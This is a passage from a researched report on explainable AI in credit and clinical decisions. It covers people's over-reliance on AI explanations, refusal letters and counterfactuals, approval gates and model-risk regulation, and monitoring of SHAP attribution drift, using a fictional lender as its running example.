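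The effort of checking may be another cause. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice was less work than doing the task. This could explain much of the disagreement between experiments. If an AI suggests a route through a network and shows each step, anyone can add up the distances. If a credit model attributes 11 points of risk to missed payments, a loan officer can check whether the applicant missed them, if the screen links to the source records, but not whether 11 is the right number or whether the applicant will default.

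Language models can present wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. In experiments reported in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65% of confidently worded answers. The estimated chance that someone would rely on a wrong answer worded this way was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old, but a newer model that makes fewer errors could still be persuasive when it is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that language models' explanations make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

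A bad explanation can be harmful even when the advice is correct. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes studies in which people picked up flawed reasoning from incorrect explanations and kept using it after the AI was removed. For example, a loan officer following an AI's advice could approve the right loans for months while learning flawed reasons for approving them from its explanations.

### Designs that make people think first

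Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts the habit of accepting advice. One version asks people to make their own decision before they see the AI's. In a nutrition task with 199 people, three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with two ordinary ways of showing explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that worked best were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

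Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also reports an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such designs failed to reduce the bias the AI introduced. If a lender makes officers record a decision before they see the model's answer, they might just enter a hurried guess and then adopt the model's answer.

Another approach gives people only part of the explanation, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding shortest paths and 210 correcting text. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People could check the suggestions fairly easily in both tasks, so this result fits the idea that the effort checking takes matters.

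Showing the AI's confidence is easy, and people who saw it in Bansal and colleagues' experiments did well. However, everyone in those experiments who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the results don't show how much the confidence figure contributed.

Showing people evidence for and against an AI's recommendation has had disappointing results so far. Bansal and colleagues tried a design that also gave the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. One possible reason is that a person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists did worse with a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short explanation. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they chose it in 63% of cases if its explanation was correct and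 80% if the explanation was also wrong.

Changing the form of the advice may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. A biased AI's recommendations led them to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI flagged something about the case without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. The fictional lender could try this by replacing "refuse" with "three missed payments in 24 months". It could also warn its officers about the model's known errors. Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI in a medical setting.

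### What a refused applicant can do with an explanation

An applicant doesn't oversee the model and usually sees only one of its decisions. They may want to understand a refusal, contest it or get a different answer next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting, which aims to change a past decision, from recourse, which aims to change a future one.

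Suppose one of the applicant's three missed payments belongs to somebody else with the same name. A letter that lists the three payments with their dates gives the applicant a reason to look for the mistake, but a letter saying that a higher income would have secured the loan does not. The counterfactual-style explanation that the CJEU suggested in CK's case is therefore more useful for recourse than for contesting an error, unless it varies the data that are wrong.

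Counterfactuals suit recourse better, but they can mislead. Suppose the letter says that an income of £38,000 would have been enough. The applicant finds a job that pays £40,000 and takes out a loan for a car to commute. Their debt ratio rises, and the model rejects them again. The letter was correct about the original application, but the applicant reasonably took it as a promise. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), drawing on earlier work, notes that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there.

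*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that the natural reading of a counterfactual can be false for a complex model, and proposes adding a statement of what the recipient can safely conclude. The lender could produce this statement by rerunning the model with an income of £38,000 and a range of plausible changes to the other inputs. If modest increases in debt often reversed the approval, the letter should say that the income figure applies only if the applicant's debts stay the same.

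User studies reviewed in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) suggest that people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important inputs. But a counterfactual that doesn't suit the person's needs may be worse than a list. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tested which changes people would accept, with 20 people in a pilot and 41 in realistic credit scenarios.

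Most of this evidence is about what people prefer or expect to find useful, and it is much weaker on whether explanations help them win appeals or get a loan later. The lender could test this by comparing two versions of its letter and counting how many recipients of each correct an error, appeal successfully or qualify within a year.

### When an explanation counts as a safeguard

A rule that treats an explanation as a safeguard against the model's errors works only if officers catch more errors with the explanation than without it. The experiments don't justify assuming that they do. The lender may still have to provide explanations because applicants have a right to them or validators need them. But it shouldn't drop other checks, such as a second review, just because the officer's screen now shows SHAP values.

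An organisation can test whether explanations help its own staff oversee AI. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. The test has to include cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a positive result, but it used only cases in which the advice was correct, so it couldn't show whether people would catch errors.

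Suppose 30 officers each judge 60 old applications, with the same few minutes per file that they have at work. They see 20 with no model, 20 with its recommendation and 20 with an explanation too, and the lender rotates the files so that each appears in all three conditions. In a quarter of the files, the lender has planted a fault that a careful officer could find, such as a monthly income entered as annual, which makes the recommendation wrong. The results might be:

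| Officers' correct decisions | No model | Recommendation | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right (450 decisions) | 76% | 90% | 94% |
| Recommendation wrong (150 decisions) | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Expected in real use, if 10% are wrong | 75.4% | 86.0% | 88.6% |

Officers catch fewer of the model's errors with the explanation, so it isn't a safeguard if they are there to catch those errors. It does raise overall accuracy by 2.6 points, and a lender that looked only at the last row would probably adopt it, but the model alone would be right 90% of the time.

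The 10-point fall in errors caught could be due to chance. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 point better to 21 points worse, and decisions by the same officer aren't independent. The lender couldn't conclude that the explanation does harm, but it would have no evidence that the explanation helps officers catch errors. The lender should decide before the test how large an improvement it needs.

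The lender can also test whether officers read the reasons at all. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly gave doctors false explanations by shuffling which contribution went with which input. If the lender's officers make the same decisions with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the reasons aren't affecting their decisions. The lender should tell the officers about the false explanations afterwards, so that nobody uses the wrong reasons on real applications.

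## How do explanation requirements become conditions of approval?

The fictional lender's tests make no difference if it can release the model whatever the results. Someone first has to write down which results the model needs for release, who checks them and who can refuse to approve it.

### Turning a vague demand into a test

Software engineers distinguish functional requirements, which cover what a system does, from quality requirements, which cover how well it does it. "The system prints reasons on the refusal letter" is a functional requirement, and a system that prints the wrong reasons would still meet it. In 2019, Maximilian Köhl and colleagues argued that explainability should be treated as a quality requirement, like speed or security. By their definition, something is an explanation only if it makes a particular group of people, in a particular context, understand a particular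 aspect of the system, so a complete requirement has to specify the group, the context and the aspect.

In 2021, Larissa Chazette, Wasja Brunotte and Timo Speith catalogued other qualities that explainability can help or harm. A longer letter from the lender might help an applicant find a mistake, but it might also be harder to read, or show a fraudster which figures to falsify. The requirement below therefore limits the letter to one page.

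| Part | The lender's requirement for refusals |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Anyone whose application for a personal loan the lender refuses |
| Decision | The refusal, including the cut-off and the officer's own reason if they overruled the model |
| Content | One page with up to four reasons in order of importance, each with the applicant's own figure and the record it came from |
| Timing | With the refusal, at most 30 days after the completed application. Applicants who ask also learn, within ten working days, one realistic change that would have altered the result. |
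| Fidelity | For 200 random refusals, a validator replaces the inputs named in the letter with values typical of applicants who only just passed, and reruns the model. The predicted risk must fall further than it does, on average, when the validator replaces the same number of randomly chosen inputs. At most four letters may fail. |
| Comprehension | Thirty people who don't work in lending each read a letter. At least 24 must identify the main reason and recognise that fixing it wouldn't guarantee a loan. |

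The limit is four failures because an explanation method that failed on 5% of refusals would produce four or fewer failures in a sample of 200 only 2.6% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. With a limit of five, the same method would pass 6.2% of the time.

The test can also fail fairly good methods. A method that fails on 2% of refusals has a 37% chance of failing the test, so the developers need to aim for a failure rate of about 1%, which reduces that chance to 5%. The lender should try the test on its existing model before setting the limit, because a limit that no method can meet would effectively ban the model.

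The comprehension test is less precise. If 24 of 30 readers answer correctly, the share of all applicants who would understand the letter could be from about 61% to 92%. With 160 correct out of 200, the range would be about 74% to 85%. Some readers could also guess correctly, since many people would assume that missed payments were the main reason for any refusal. The lender can check for this by giving a second group the same letters with the reasons removed, and by including some refusals with less obvious reasons.

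### Five gates

The requirement then has to go through the lender's approval gates, each with its own evidence:

| Gate | Evidence, and who produces it | Who challenges it | Who signs | What the lender records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Purpose, risk class and draft requirement, from the lending team | Compliance staff | Head of lending | The requirement and the reason for each number in it |
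| Design | Choice of model, inputs and explanation method, from the developers | Validator | Head of lending | Rejected alternatives, settings and comparison group |
| Validation | Fidelity results, from the validator | Developers, who can point out errors in the test | Head of validation | Every failed letter, with the model and software versions |
| Release | Comprehension results, from customer researchers | Validator and compliance staff | Chief risk officer | Conditions of use and an expiry date |
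| Later changes | Description of the change, from the developers | Validator, who decides which tests to repeat | Head of validation, or the chief risk officer for a major change | Results before and after |

The head of lending signs off on the early gates because the lending team has to say what the model is for. The chief risk officer signs off on the release, rather than the head of lending, who probably has a sales target. The developers also report at the design gate how an interpretable challenger model performed, since few people will want to start again with a different type of model after validation.

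The lender sets the pass marks at intake, before anyone has results to defend. Changing a pass mark later should require the chief risk officer's signature and a written reason.

Suppose the model reaches validation and nine of the 200 letters fail. The validator reads them and finds that seven went to applicants with no credit history, although the sample contained only 14 such people. Only two of the other 186 letters failed. The lender can't release the model as it is, but it now knows where the problem is.

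After release, the tests to repeat depend on what changed:

| Change | Fidelity test | Comprehension test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new loans | Repeat | Only if new reasons appear in letters |
| New version of the SHAP software | Repeat | Not needed |
| Different cut-off | Repeat | Not needed |
| New wording in the letter | Not needed | Repeat |

The cut-off is the easiest of these to overlook because moving it doesn't alter the model. But it changes which applicants "only just passed", and the lender ranks its reasons by comparing applicants with that group.

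### What the general frameworks ask for

NIST published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. The first three are that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that the recipients should be able to understand those reasons, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. These correspond to the content, comprehension and fidelity parts of the lender's requirement. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. The lender's requirement has no equivalent. If it had mentioned applicants unlike those in the training data, the developers might have examined people with no credit history before the validator did.

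In its risk management framework, NIST asks organisations to explain, validate and document their models, and to decide whether deployment should go ahead. These steps resemble a validation gate and a release gate, but each organisation sets its own criteria for passing them.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an auditor can certify that the organisation meets it. Its controls include specifying a system's requirements, verifying the system and planning its deployment, though an organisation may omit a control if it justifies doing so. The certificate is useful evidence that a company has a working process, but a certified company could still send applicants inaccurate reasons. ISO/IEC's technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, is more useful at the design gate because it describes methods and the needs they might serve, although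 neither document sets a pass mark for explanations.

Australia's technical standard for AI in government has 148 criteria, each required or recommended, covering an AI system from design to decommissioning. Agencies must explain the system, including its capabilities and limitations, but the standard only recommends explaining its outputs to end users. Agencies must also test explainability against the system's requirements and keep monitoring it afterwards. The strength of these later checks depends on the requirements the agency wrote at the start, and an agency that wrote none about individual outputs would have very little to test.

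A proposal for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) goes further in connecting explanations to approval. Two NHS safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, already require documents such as a hazard log and a safety case, which argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanation evidence to these existing documents at five checkpoints:

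| Checkpoint | Explanation evidence | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Global rankings of inputs, and checks for bias | Hazard log |
| Validation and verification | Local explanations, and tests of changed inputs | Clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | Summary linking the model's behaviour to the safety argument | Clinical safety case |
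| Surveillance after release | Changes in explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated model that predicts sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results. Averaged SHAP values show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count, and less than expected on lactate and breathing rate. The model might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, so the team records this risk in the hazard log. After the developers add data and retrain the model, SHAP shows a better balance and LIME's explanations of individual cases agree with what doctors would expect. The team files both results as validation evidence.

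Using existing documents is sensible because the clinical safety officer who already reviews the safety case would see the explanations too. But the example gives no number for how balanced the inputs should be, so two officers could reach opposite decisions from the same chart. It also relies on explanations matching clinical expectations. An unfaithful explanation can match them, and the model may then pass because the reviewer can't see the model's mistake. Gigiu accepts that explanations can only support other safety evidence, not replace it. A fidelity test before the second checkpoint would strengthen that support.

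### SR 26-2 and US banks

American banks have had validation gates for much longer than hospitals. From 2011, they followed SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued after the financial crisis. On 17 April 2026, both agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, so it would rarely concern a lender as small as the fictional one.

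SR 26-2 covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this narrower definition of a model among the main changes from 2011. The definition would probably cover a rule list learned from repayment records but not a set of refusal rules that managers wrote by hand, even if the two looked alike on paper.

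A model's materiality largely determines how closely the bank examines it. In SR 26-2, materiality also reflects what the bank uses the model for. The bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material.

The agencies' guidance mentions interpretability in one sentence, about checking whether a model's design is sound. A reviewer can examine the theory behind some models, but for others the agencies write that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This helps a bank with an opaque credit model, such as one made of 500 boosted trees, that can't be derived from theory. A validator can now cite the guidance when using SHAP charts as evidence.

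But the "or" means a bank could compare the model with alternative models and produce no explanations. The agencies don't define interpretability measures or ask for proof of their fidelity, and the evidence concerns whether the model is sound, not whether a refused applicant received the right reasons. A bank that copied SR 26-2 into its approval policy would require validation before approval but wouldn't require explanations.

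The guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which requires reviewers with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The agencies say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on which part of the organisation the reviewers work in. That gives smaller teams some freedom in how they organise reviews, although a validator whose bonus depends on the launch date would struggle to be objective.

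Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need can start earlier, but good practice is then to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Without a deadline for completing the validation, a bank could use a model for years before finishing it.

The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The legal duty to give refused applicants specific reasons hasn't changed, but banks have less official material to work from because the OCC withdrew several older documents on the same day. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models among the withdrawn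 documents.

### The missing guidance on generative AI

SR 26-2 also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to cover. If a bank used a language model to read payslips and a boosted-tree model to score the applicant, the guidance would apply only to the scoring model. The bank would have to decide for itself how to check the language model under its general risk management.

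American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this omission. The column agrees that rules built for statistical models were a poor fit for language models, but objects to removing one framework without providing another. It says examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these systems. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has also asked whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

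In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They hadn't done so by mid-June, according to DefenseStorm (2026), and on 9 July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by late November. The request would only collect comments, so joint guidance is probably a long way off.

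The OCC, acting alone, filled part of the gap with its November framework for examiners. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider explainability when it classifies the risk of a use, along with factors such as how reversible the decision is and how much the system does on its own. For example, the OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The bank may also give someone authority to approve the system at "meaningful lifecycle gates".

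The framework uses "may" throughout. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. A prudent bank would probably do so anyway, since its examiners will have read it. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September.

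### Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority took a firmer line in SS1/23, its supervisory statement on model risk, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks must make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, which makes it easier to identify who signs off.

Under SS1/23, a bank rating its models may count poor interpretability or explainability as part of a model's complexity, which can put the model in a higher tier and bring more intensive validation. SS1/23 also defines a model more broadly than SR 26-2 does, because the output can be qualitative. A language model that writes a credit assessment could therefore count as a model in the UK but not in the US.

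Canada's financial regulator published the final version of guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. E-23 covers federally regulated banks and insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions must rate each model's risk and manage that risk from design through review and deployment to retirement, with stricter controls for riskier models.

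An international bank could satisfy the UK, Canadian and US regulators by following the strictest of them on each point. It would have a named executive, as in the UK, include AI in its model inventory, as in Canada, and subject its models to effective challenge, as in the US. It would still have to set its own pass marks, because none of the three regulators has set a level of fidelity for explanations.

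### When a model falls short

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose members oversee insurers around the world, considered in a 2025 paper what an insurer can do if it can't explain a model well enough. It can use a simpler model, restrict how it uses the model, or add compensating controls. The fictional lender could apply any of these to its applicants with no credit history:

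- It could score them with its additive model, whose reasons it can read directly.
- It could take them out of the opaque model's scope and have loan officers decide.
- It could keep the opaque model for everyone, but have a second officer check the reasons whenever it refuses someone in this group.

A compensating control has to address the actual failure. The lender's model gives some people wrong reasons, so checking its predictions more often wouldn't help them. The second officer might help if they can see enough of the file to work out the real reason, but they will approve the same wrong letter if they can see only the same SHAP values.

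Restriction is more reliable, but it takes staff time. In the sample, 7% of refusals went to people with no credit history. If the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, that is 700 files, or about 230 hours of work at 20 minutes each. Files for applicants whom the officers accept would add to that total. The additive model would be cheaper if it predicts this group's repayments about as well, which the lender can check.

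Whichever option it chooses, the lender should test a new sample of 200 refusals. It can't remove the 14 cases from the original sample and count two failures in 186 as a pass, because it chose the restriction after seeing which letters failed, so some of the improvement could be luck.

The chief risk officer then has to record the exception, including the group it covers, the person responsible and the date it ends. As with waivers for banks, an exception without an end date can quietly become normal practice.

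### Models from an outside supplier

A lender that buys its credit model faces the same requirement with much less access, because the supplier may treat the code, training data and method as trade secrets. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve accepts that this happens but expects the same principles to apply. A bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and have it validated by its own staff or outsiders. The UK's SS1/23 similarly expects banks to make sure that a supplier's model has been validated to the bank's own standards.

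How much a buyer can test depends on the access it negotiates:

| Test | Access the lender needs |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Only the letters |
| Fidelity | Permission to run the model on altered applications |
| Shuffling the outcomes and retraining | The training data and code |

The comprehension test is therefore always possible. The fidelity test is possible even for a secret model, as long as the supplier allows enough queries. For each of the 200 refusals, the lender might run the model once with the named inputs replaced and 20 times with randomly chosen inputs replaced, which makes 4,200 queries. At 50p each, these would cost an affordable £2,100. But many contracts for credit scores allow the buyer to score only real applicants, so the lender has to ask for permission to run the test before it signs.

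The lender also needs notice of updates. If the supplier retrains the model without telling the lender, the lender can't apply its approval gate for later changes, and its letters may start giving reasons that it tested on a different model. A contract could require 60 days' notice and access to both versions, so that the lender can run the fidelity test on the new one before switching. It should also let the lender keep using the old version if the new one fails.

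A supplier may offer its own fidelity report instead. This is better than nothing, but the report will usually cover all the supplier's customers together, and the lender's applicants may be younger or have shorter credit histories. The supplier also has a commercial reason to choose an easy test. If it refuses both testing and an independent review, the lender has the same options as with its own model, and can also buy from another supplier.

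US rules here may change. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced the banking agencies' proposed new guidance on managing risks from third parties. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced in November that the agencies had extended the comment period, so banks are still waiting for a final version.

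### How many organisations do this?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms in British finance in 2024, and 81% of those using AI used some explanation method. But 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, compared with 34% that said they understood it completely. The regulators linked this partial understanding mainly to models bought from other companies, which made up a third of all AI uses, about twice the share in 2022.

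Companies elsewhere seemed to be doing less about the explainability of generative AI. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents considered explainability a key risk of adopting it, but only 17% said they were working to reduce that risk. Both surveys are now about two years old, and AI use has grown a lot since. They also measure only whether firms are doing something, so a firm that runs SHAP once and files the chart would look the same as one that blocks a release when the explanations fail.

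Cost estimates tend to cover a whole set of rules. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It expected human oversight to cost the user another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These forecasts don't separate out the cost of explanations.

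An organisation can measure the effect of its approval gates from records it already keeps. For each model, the lender could count how often the fidelity or comprehension test led to a change, how many working days the tests took, and how many customers later complained about wrong or confusing reasons. If 20 models in a row passed without changes, the lender should slip in a set of letters with shuffled reasons and see whether its validator rejects them.

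## How can explanations feed monitoring and risk management?

Approval tests measure a model's performance only at the time of testing. After release, the model keeps applying what it learned from past loans while applicants, data suppliers and the economy change. Organisations therefore monitor models in use, as the EU AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems.

Most monitoring covers accuracy and inputs. The lender checks whether its predictions came true, and whether this month's applications resemble the training data. Explanations can add a check on whether the model still relies on the same inputs as it did at approval. (Language models need other monitors, including some that read the model's internal activity.)

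### Waiting for the defaults

Accuracy is the most useful thing to monitor, but a lender has to wait to measure it. Suppose the fictional lender counts a loan as a default if the borrower stops paying within a year. If a fault in January raises the default rate on new loans from 6% to 8%, the lender won't have complete figures for January's loans until the following January. By then it will have made 8,000 loans, with 160 extra defaults costing £640,000. Finding the fault after a month would cut this to about 13 extra defaults, costing £53,000. Early defaults would give the lender some warning, but it could easily mistake a few of them for bad luck.

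*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the "blind period" and tests what monitors can detect during it. Solozobov used about 590,000 online transactions and a simple fraud model trained on the first month. When he added noise to some of the inputs in later months, monitors that needed no outcomes detected the change every time. He then left the inputs alone and relabelled most of the fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until the last month had a fraud rate of 0.2% instead of 3.4%. Every monitor gave the same readings as before the relabelling.

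This result was almost inevitable, because the monitors used only the inputs and the model's outputs, and neither had changed. The change was concept drift, in which the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. For example, if interest rates rise, people with two missed payments might start defaulting twice as often, even though their applications look the same as last year's. The lender's model would still make the same predictions for them, and SHAP would produce the same explanations.

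Input monitors can also fail when the inputs do change. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal. When outcomes arrived a month late, an alarm based on them never went off during the simulation, which covered about 34 days.

### Attribution drift and NDCG

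To measure attribution drift, the lender averages the size of each input's SHAP value across the training data, does the same for this month's applicants, and compares the two. One common way to compare them is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that comes from search engines, where it gives a high score for putting the most useful results at the top:

DCG = sum over positions i of a(input in position i) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

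NDCG = DCG for the live order ÷ DCG for the training order

Here, a is an input's average attribution in training. The formula divides the first input's attribution by 1, the second's by 1.585 and the third's by 2, so the top positions get the most weight.

Suppose the lender's average attributions in training are 0.50 for missed payments, 0.30 for debt ratio and 0.20 for income. In live use the order reverses to income, debt ratio, missed payments:

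- Live order: 0.20 + 0.30 ÷ 1.585 + 0.50 ÷ 2 = 0.639
- Training order: 0.50 + 0.30 ÷ 1.585 + 0.20 ÷ 2 = 0.789
- NDCG: 0.639 ÷ 0.789 = 0.81

Amazon's cloud business sells a monitoring tool that raises an alert when NDCG falls below 0.90, according to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*. The lender would therefore get an alert. With three inputs there are only six possible orders:

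| Live order | NDCG | Alert below 0.90? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, debt ratio, income | 1.00 | No |
| Missed payments, income, debt ratio | 0.98 | No |
| Debt ratio, missed payments, income | 0.91 | No |
| Debt ratio, income, missed payments | 0.86 | Yes |
| Income, missed payments, debt ratio | 0.84 | Yes |
| Income, debt ratio, missed payments | 0.81 | Yes |

In the third row, debt ratio has overtaken missed payments as the most important input. This could change the main reason given in thousands of letters, but it triggers no alert. A lender that wants to catch such changes needs a higher threshold, perhaps 0.95.

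NDCG also misses any change in the size of the attributions that leaves their order intact, because it uses the live attributions only to rank the inputs. If the live attributions became 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, missed payments would have lost more than a quarter of their weight and income would have gained more than half, but NDCG would still be 1. It would also be 1 if the attribution for missed payments rose to 0.90 and the other inputs had almost no influence on the model.

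The simplest remedy is to monitor each input's average separately. Amazon's tool also publishes these averages, as AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis* explains, so a customer can set an alarm on each. The averages also help after an NDCG alert, because the alert covers all the inputs together and its format, given in AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, has no field for the input responsible.

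NDCG handles near-ties well. If the training attributions were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, even completely reversing their order would give a score of 0.99, so the lender wouldn't get alerts every time two almost equal inputs swapped places.

### Explanation shift

A ranking of averages discards most of the information in the explanations. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing the full sets of SHAP values instead. The lender would calculate SHAP values for this month's applications and for some older ones held back from training, then train a second, simple model to tell from the SHAP values alone which period an application came from. If the second model does no better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.5), the credit model is treating the two groups alike. If the second model does much better, its weights show which inputs' attributions have changed.

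Monitoring SHAP values avoids alarms about input changes that don't affect the model's predictions. In one of Mougan and colleagues' tests, an input unrelated to the outcome shifted. A monitor comparing inputs would have raised an alarm, but the SHAP values and predictions stayed the same.

Monitoring SHAP values can also reveal changes in how inputs combine. In another test, two unrelated inputs became slightly correlated while the distribution of each stayed the same. Tests on each input separately found no change, but the SHAP values clearly differed because the model used the two inputs together. A monitor that compared all the raw inputs jointly could also have found the change. In lending, this kind of change might happen if high debts and low incomes started to occur in the same people more often.

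Changes in the data can also cancel out in a model's predictions. Suppose new applicants have fewer missed payments but more debt, so the lender's refusal rate stays the same. Monitoring the predictions would not reveal the change, but the attributions would show that the lender was refusing people for different reasons. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that with Shapley values, predictions can't change without the attributions changing too. The attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and the average, so two applicants with different predictions must differ in at least one attribution.

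All these gains are limited to detecting changes in the applications, because the same application always gets the same attributions as long as the model and the SHAP settings stay fixed. Mougan and colleagues accept that their method can't detect concept drift. It monitors inputs better because it weights them by how the model uses them, but it can't replace monitoring outcomes.

### Do attribution alerts find faults earlier?

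*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes attribution drift as a possible "early signal of potential degradation in model accuracy", but its case study tests alarms for bias, not for attributions.

*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes how a Google engineer received an alert in October 2019 that one input had become less important to a model recommending content to billions of users. The example shows that such alerts can be useful in a live system, but one success doesn't show how many other alerts revealed no problem, or whether a simple check on that input would have caught the problem just as quickly.

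*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* also applied SHAP, to study how COVID-19 affected a model that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.83 during the first wave. SHAP helped explain the change afterwards, but it would not have been needed to detect it, because a simple count of patients would have shown that arrivals had dropped sharply.

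Evidence from real loans is mixed. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, trained a model on Lending Club loans made up to 2016 and compared its SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018. They were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996 and the same top five inputs. Tiwari also measured changes in the inputs with the population stability index (PSI), which divides an input into bands and compares the share of applicants in each:

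PSI = sum over bands of (live share − training share) × ln(live share ÷ training share)

Lenders commonly treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as a significant change. In 2018, the PSI for the share of available credit that borrowers were using reached 0.33. The model's AUC stayed at 0.71, so a PSI alarm would have prompted an investigation of a change that hadn't made the model worse at ranking borrowers. An alarm based on the attribution ranking would rightly not have gone off.

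But the attribution ranking did not show that the model's predictions of default had become less reliable. Of the borrowers it predicted would default, 35% did so in 2017 and only 26% in 2018, partly because fewer borrowers defaulted overall. A lender that kept the same cut-off would have refused more people who would have repaid.

Attributions can stay stable while a model gets much worse. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to the inputs of trained models. On one artificial dataset, a random forest's AUC fell by about 0.10, yet SHAP's top five inputs stayed in the same order. When they added noise to age and race in the COMPAS data on reoffending, the share of non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. SHAP's top five inputs, which didn't include age before or after the noise was added,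 didn't show this increase in errors.

Zafar and colleagues recommend combining SHAP with three other monitors and auditing the model if any of them raises an alert. Their system raised an alert in all 22 combinations of data, change and model that they report, including one where the AUC stayed the same. They ran no test without drift, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and a system that always raised an alert would have produced the same results. They acknowledge that staff may start ignoring the alerts.

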